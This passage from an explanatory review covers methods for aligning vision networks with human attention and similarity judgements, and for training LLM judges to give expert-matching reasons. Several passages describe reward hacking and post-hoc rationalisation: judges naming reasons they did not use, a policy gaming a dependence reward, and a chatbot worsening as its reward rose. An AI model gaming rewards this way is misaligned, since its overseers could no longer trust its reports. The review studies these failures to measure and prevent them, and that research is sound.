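Making a cue useless tells a network what to avoid, while a human importance map tells it what to use. Fel and colleagues trained four image networks on the human maps from the ClickMe game. They changed the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = classification error + λ₁ × mismatch with the human map + λ₂ × size of the network's weights

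The two λs set the weight of each added term. To calculate the mismatch, the method rescales the network's gradient map and the human map to the same average and spread, then sets everything below average to zero so that only the important regions count. It then compares the maps at several resolutions and adds up the differences. Photographs without a human map contribute only to the other two terms.

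For a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people. Its accuracy on ImageNet also rose by 4%. Two other networks improved similarly, and the fourth agreed much more with the human maps but was hardly more accurate.

Since the loss rewards human-looking maps directly, a network might learn to produce them without changing how it decides. Two further tests by Fel and colleagues make this less likely. Agreement also improved on maps from a different game, played by two people. The trained networks, especially the vision transformer, also became more human-like at detecting animals when only some of the important parts were visible. The loss did not directly reward this, so the networks probably learned to make better use of those parts.

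These tests don't show whether the networks stopped using the background when it was visible. An experimenter could find out by measuring how much accuracy each network loses when the backgrounds are changed, both before and after the training. All the pictures came from ImageNet, so the results are only weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of picture.

Developers could train a reward model the same way, replacing the maps with passages that people marked. This would work best where people mark similar passages. The two human-rights lawyers often marked different ones, so a reward model trained on one lawyer's marks might learn that lawyer's habits.

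### Training on what people find similar

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead used people's judgements of similarity. These came from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out.

Collecting enough of these choices to train large networks would be expensive, so the team first trained a "teacher" network on an existing collection. The teacher matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the 66.7% limit set by people's disagreement with one another. The team then ran the teacher on new sets of three ImageNet photographs and trained other networks to match the probabilities it gave to each choice.

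Before this training, a standard vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of shared colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, guessing would match the majority's choice 33% of the time. The original networks matched it 36–57% of the time, and the retrained networks 66–69%.

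The networks also did better on tasks other than choosing the odd one out. When they had only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved on test pictures from different subgroups than the training pictures, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify. This is better evidence of an effect on new data than Fel and colleagues have for their method.

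It is weaker evidence about which parts of a picture the networks use, because similarity judgements record how people group objects, not which parts they look at. A network could learn to group lizards with other animals by their scales alone. Testing for this would again require editing the pictures.

### Rewarding an expert's reasons

LLM judges write their reasons, so developers can reward the reasons directly. Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency as a measure, also used the expert explanations in HelpSteer3 to train judges. A second model again matches the judge's reasons with the expert's points, and the judge receives this reward:

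reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reason score is average precision, a standard measure that is higher when reasons matching the expert's appear earlier in the judge's list. For each matching reason, it takes the fraction of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, that match. The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of reasons the expert gave.

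Suppose the expert made four points and the judge gives three reasons.

| Judge's reasons, in order | Reason score | Verdict | Combined reward | Reward for the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, match, no match | (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50 | Correct | 0.50 | 1 |
| No match, match, match | (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29 | Correct | 0.29 | 1 |
| No matches | 0 | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Match, match, no match | 0.50 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

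In training, the judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the first three judgements in the table earn the same reward, so training does not push the judge to find the expert's reasons.

Wang and colleagues trained otherwise identical judges with each reward. They then measured rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on creative writing, which was not in the training data. They also counted one-sided praise, meaning reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other.

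| Training | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 | 18% |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62% |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. It more often wrote general remarks, such as that the code had a logical error, without saying where the error was. Wang and colleagues think this happened because careful checking did little to increase the reward.

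The combined reward raised consistency much less in creative writing. The judge trained with it scored only 0.014 higher than the untrained judge, a difference that comes from only 207 examples and may be due to chance. It scored 0.085 higher than the judge trained on verdicts alone. On unfamiliar material, then, rewarding reasons mainly prevented the decline that verdict-only training caused.

The judges' verdicts improved too. The next table gives their accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

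| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Wang and colleagues also used the larger judges to train chatbots. The chatbot trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, and the other chatbot scored 62.0%. On difficult prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

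The gains in accuracy suggest that the training changed more than the wording of the judges' reasons. The judges may have learned to check more of each answer before deciding. But the published RM-Bench scores don't separate the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. Scores on the Hard ones, where style favours the wrong answer, would show whether the training also made the judges rely less on style.

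### Do other teams find the same?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent replication. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University and the company StepFun, gave a judge a reward of 1 if its verdict was correct and its reasons agreed with a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with reasons that didn't match the reference.

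| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| Verdict only | 44.6% | 46.9% |
| Verdict and reasons | 34.6% | 29.2% |

Rewarding reasons helped both models. Training on verdicts alone made the larger model's reasons worse, as Wang and colleagues had found, but not the smaller model's. On two other benchmarks, it made both models' reasons worse.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, merging several people's comments to produce those for HelpSteer3. In the final tests, it also decided whether a judge's reasons matched those explanations. The trained judges may therefore have learned partly to explain their verdicts as Gemini does. Gemini's own reasons failed to match in only 5.6% of its correct verdicts, the lowest rate of any model tested.

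Chatbots tended to perform better when trained with judges whose reasons more often matched people's. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, chose the right answer about 74–75% of the time, but their reasons failed to match people's in 40% and 59% of correct verdicts, respectively. A chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues compared in this way, a score that required both a correct verdict and matching reasons predicted the chatbots' performance much better than accuracy did. The comparison included only a few judges, several of them versions of the same model.

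In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues, a separate team at Alibaba, added a bonus for matching a human critique instead of multiplying two scores. The bonus raised a small judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. When the judge could earn the bonus even with a wrong verdict, the average was 62.8%. Since few datasets include human critiques, the team trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without them. That model became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, so the team had to keep updating it during training.

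These studies all used HelpSteer3, and most of the judges came from the same family of models. They support the finding that rewarding reasons improves both reasons and verdicts, but they don't test it with a different group of experts.

### Evidence used or evidence named?

A judge can earn a reward for giving the reasons an expert would give, even if it didn't need them to reach its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the scores for reasons and verdict discourages such contradictions. But when the longer answer is better, a judge could still earn a high reward by picking it for its length and then listing the faults an expert would find in the other answer.

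*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, points out that this problem affects any reward based only on the text, because genuine reasoning and a justification added afterwards can read the same. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), for example, researchers trained a system to name the facial movements behind its judgement of a person's emotion. When they removed one of these movements from the system's internal description of the face, the explanation stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. The system had learned which movements usually go with which emotions, and named them on that basis.

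There is also evidence that written reasons can affect a verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a model that can fill in the parts of a text in any order, so the researchers could insert a wrong verdict first and then have the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In most of the others, the model defended the wrong verdict with bad logic or invented facts. When the researchers fed the flawed justifications back to the model and let it choose the verdict, its choice depended strongly on the quality of the justification. If LLM judges work similarly, better reasons could lead to better verdicts.

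Developers can reward this dependence directly. *Why2Speak* (2026) does so for a model that has to decide whether to intervene:

reward = 1 × (1 + 0.3 × dependence) for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one

Dependence is 1 if the model decides differently after finishing its reasoning than when the researchers cut the reasoning short, and 0 otherwise. A model could exploit this reward by favouring the wrong decision until its last sentence. The reward also doesn't require reasons that people would accept.

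Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained judges without using reasons from experts in *Judging the Justification*. Their method scores a judge's explanation on whether the answers support its claims, whether it covers the important differences between them, and whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict. Training favours the better explanation even when two judgements reach the same correct verdict. A language model decides which differences are important, so the standard partly reflects a model's judgement rather than people's.

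The team also tested whether the explanations responded to evidence. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, such as a fault. The share of explanations that took account of the edit rose after training from 64.5% to 88.9% for one judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for another. Both judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers, which should not affect the verdict. After training, the Qwen3-8B judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 81.4% of pairs, up from 67.9%, although the training had not targeted order.

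The edits show that the explanations follow the evidence more closely, but they don't show that the verdicts depend on the explanations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how the judges decide. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, tests whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by inserting reasoning that argues for a different answer and checking whether the model's answer changes.

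A fuller test would train two copies of the same judge, one on verdicts alone and one on verdicts and reasons, and give both the same edited answers. One edit would correct the fault that an expert found decisive, and another would change only the length. The table shows invented results for two judges that score the same on rationale consistency and for a third trained on verdicts alone.

| Invented judge | Rationale consistency | Verdicts that change when the fault is corrected | Verdicts that change when only the length changes |
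|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts alone | 0.21 | 40% | 30% |
| Trained on reasons, uses different evidence | 0.37 | 70% | 10% |
| Trained on reasons, only names different evidence | 0.37 | 40% | 30% |

The answers should come from a collection that neither judge trained on, and experts from outside HelpSteer3 should identify the decisive faults. Otherwise the second judge's results might reflect only what it had learned about the faults HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention.
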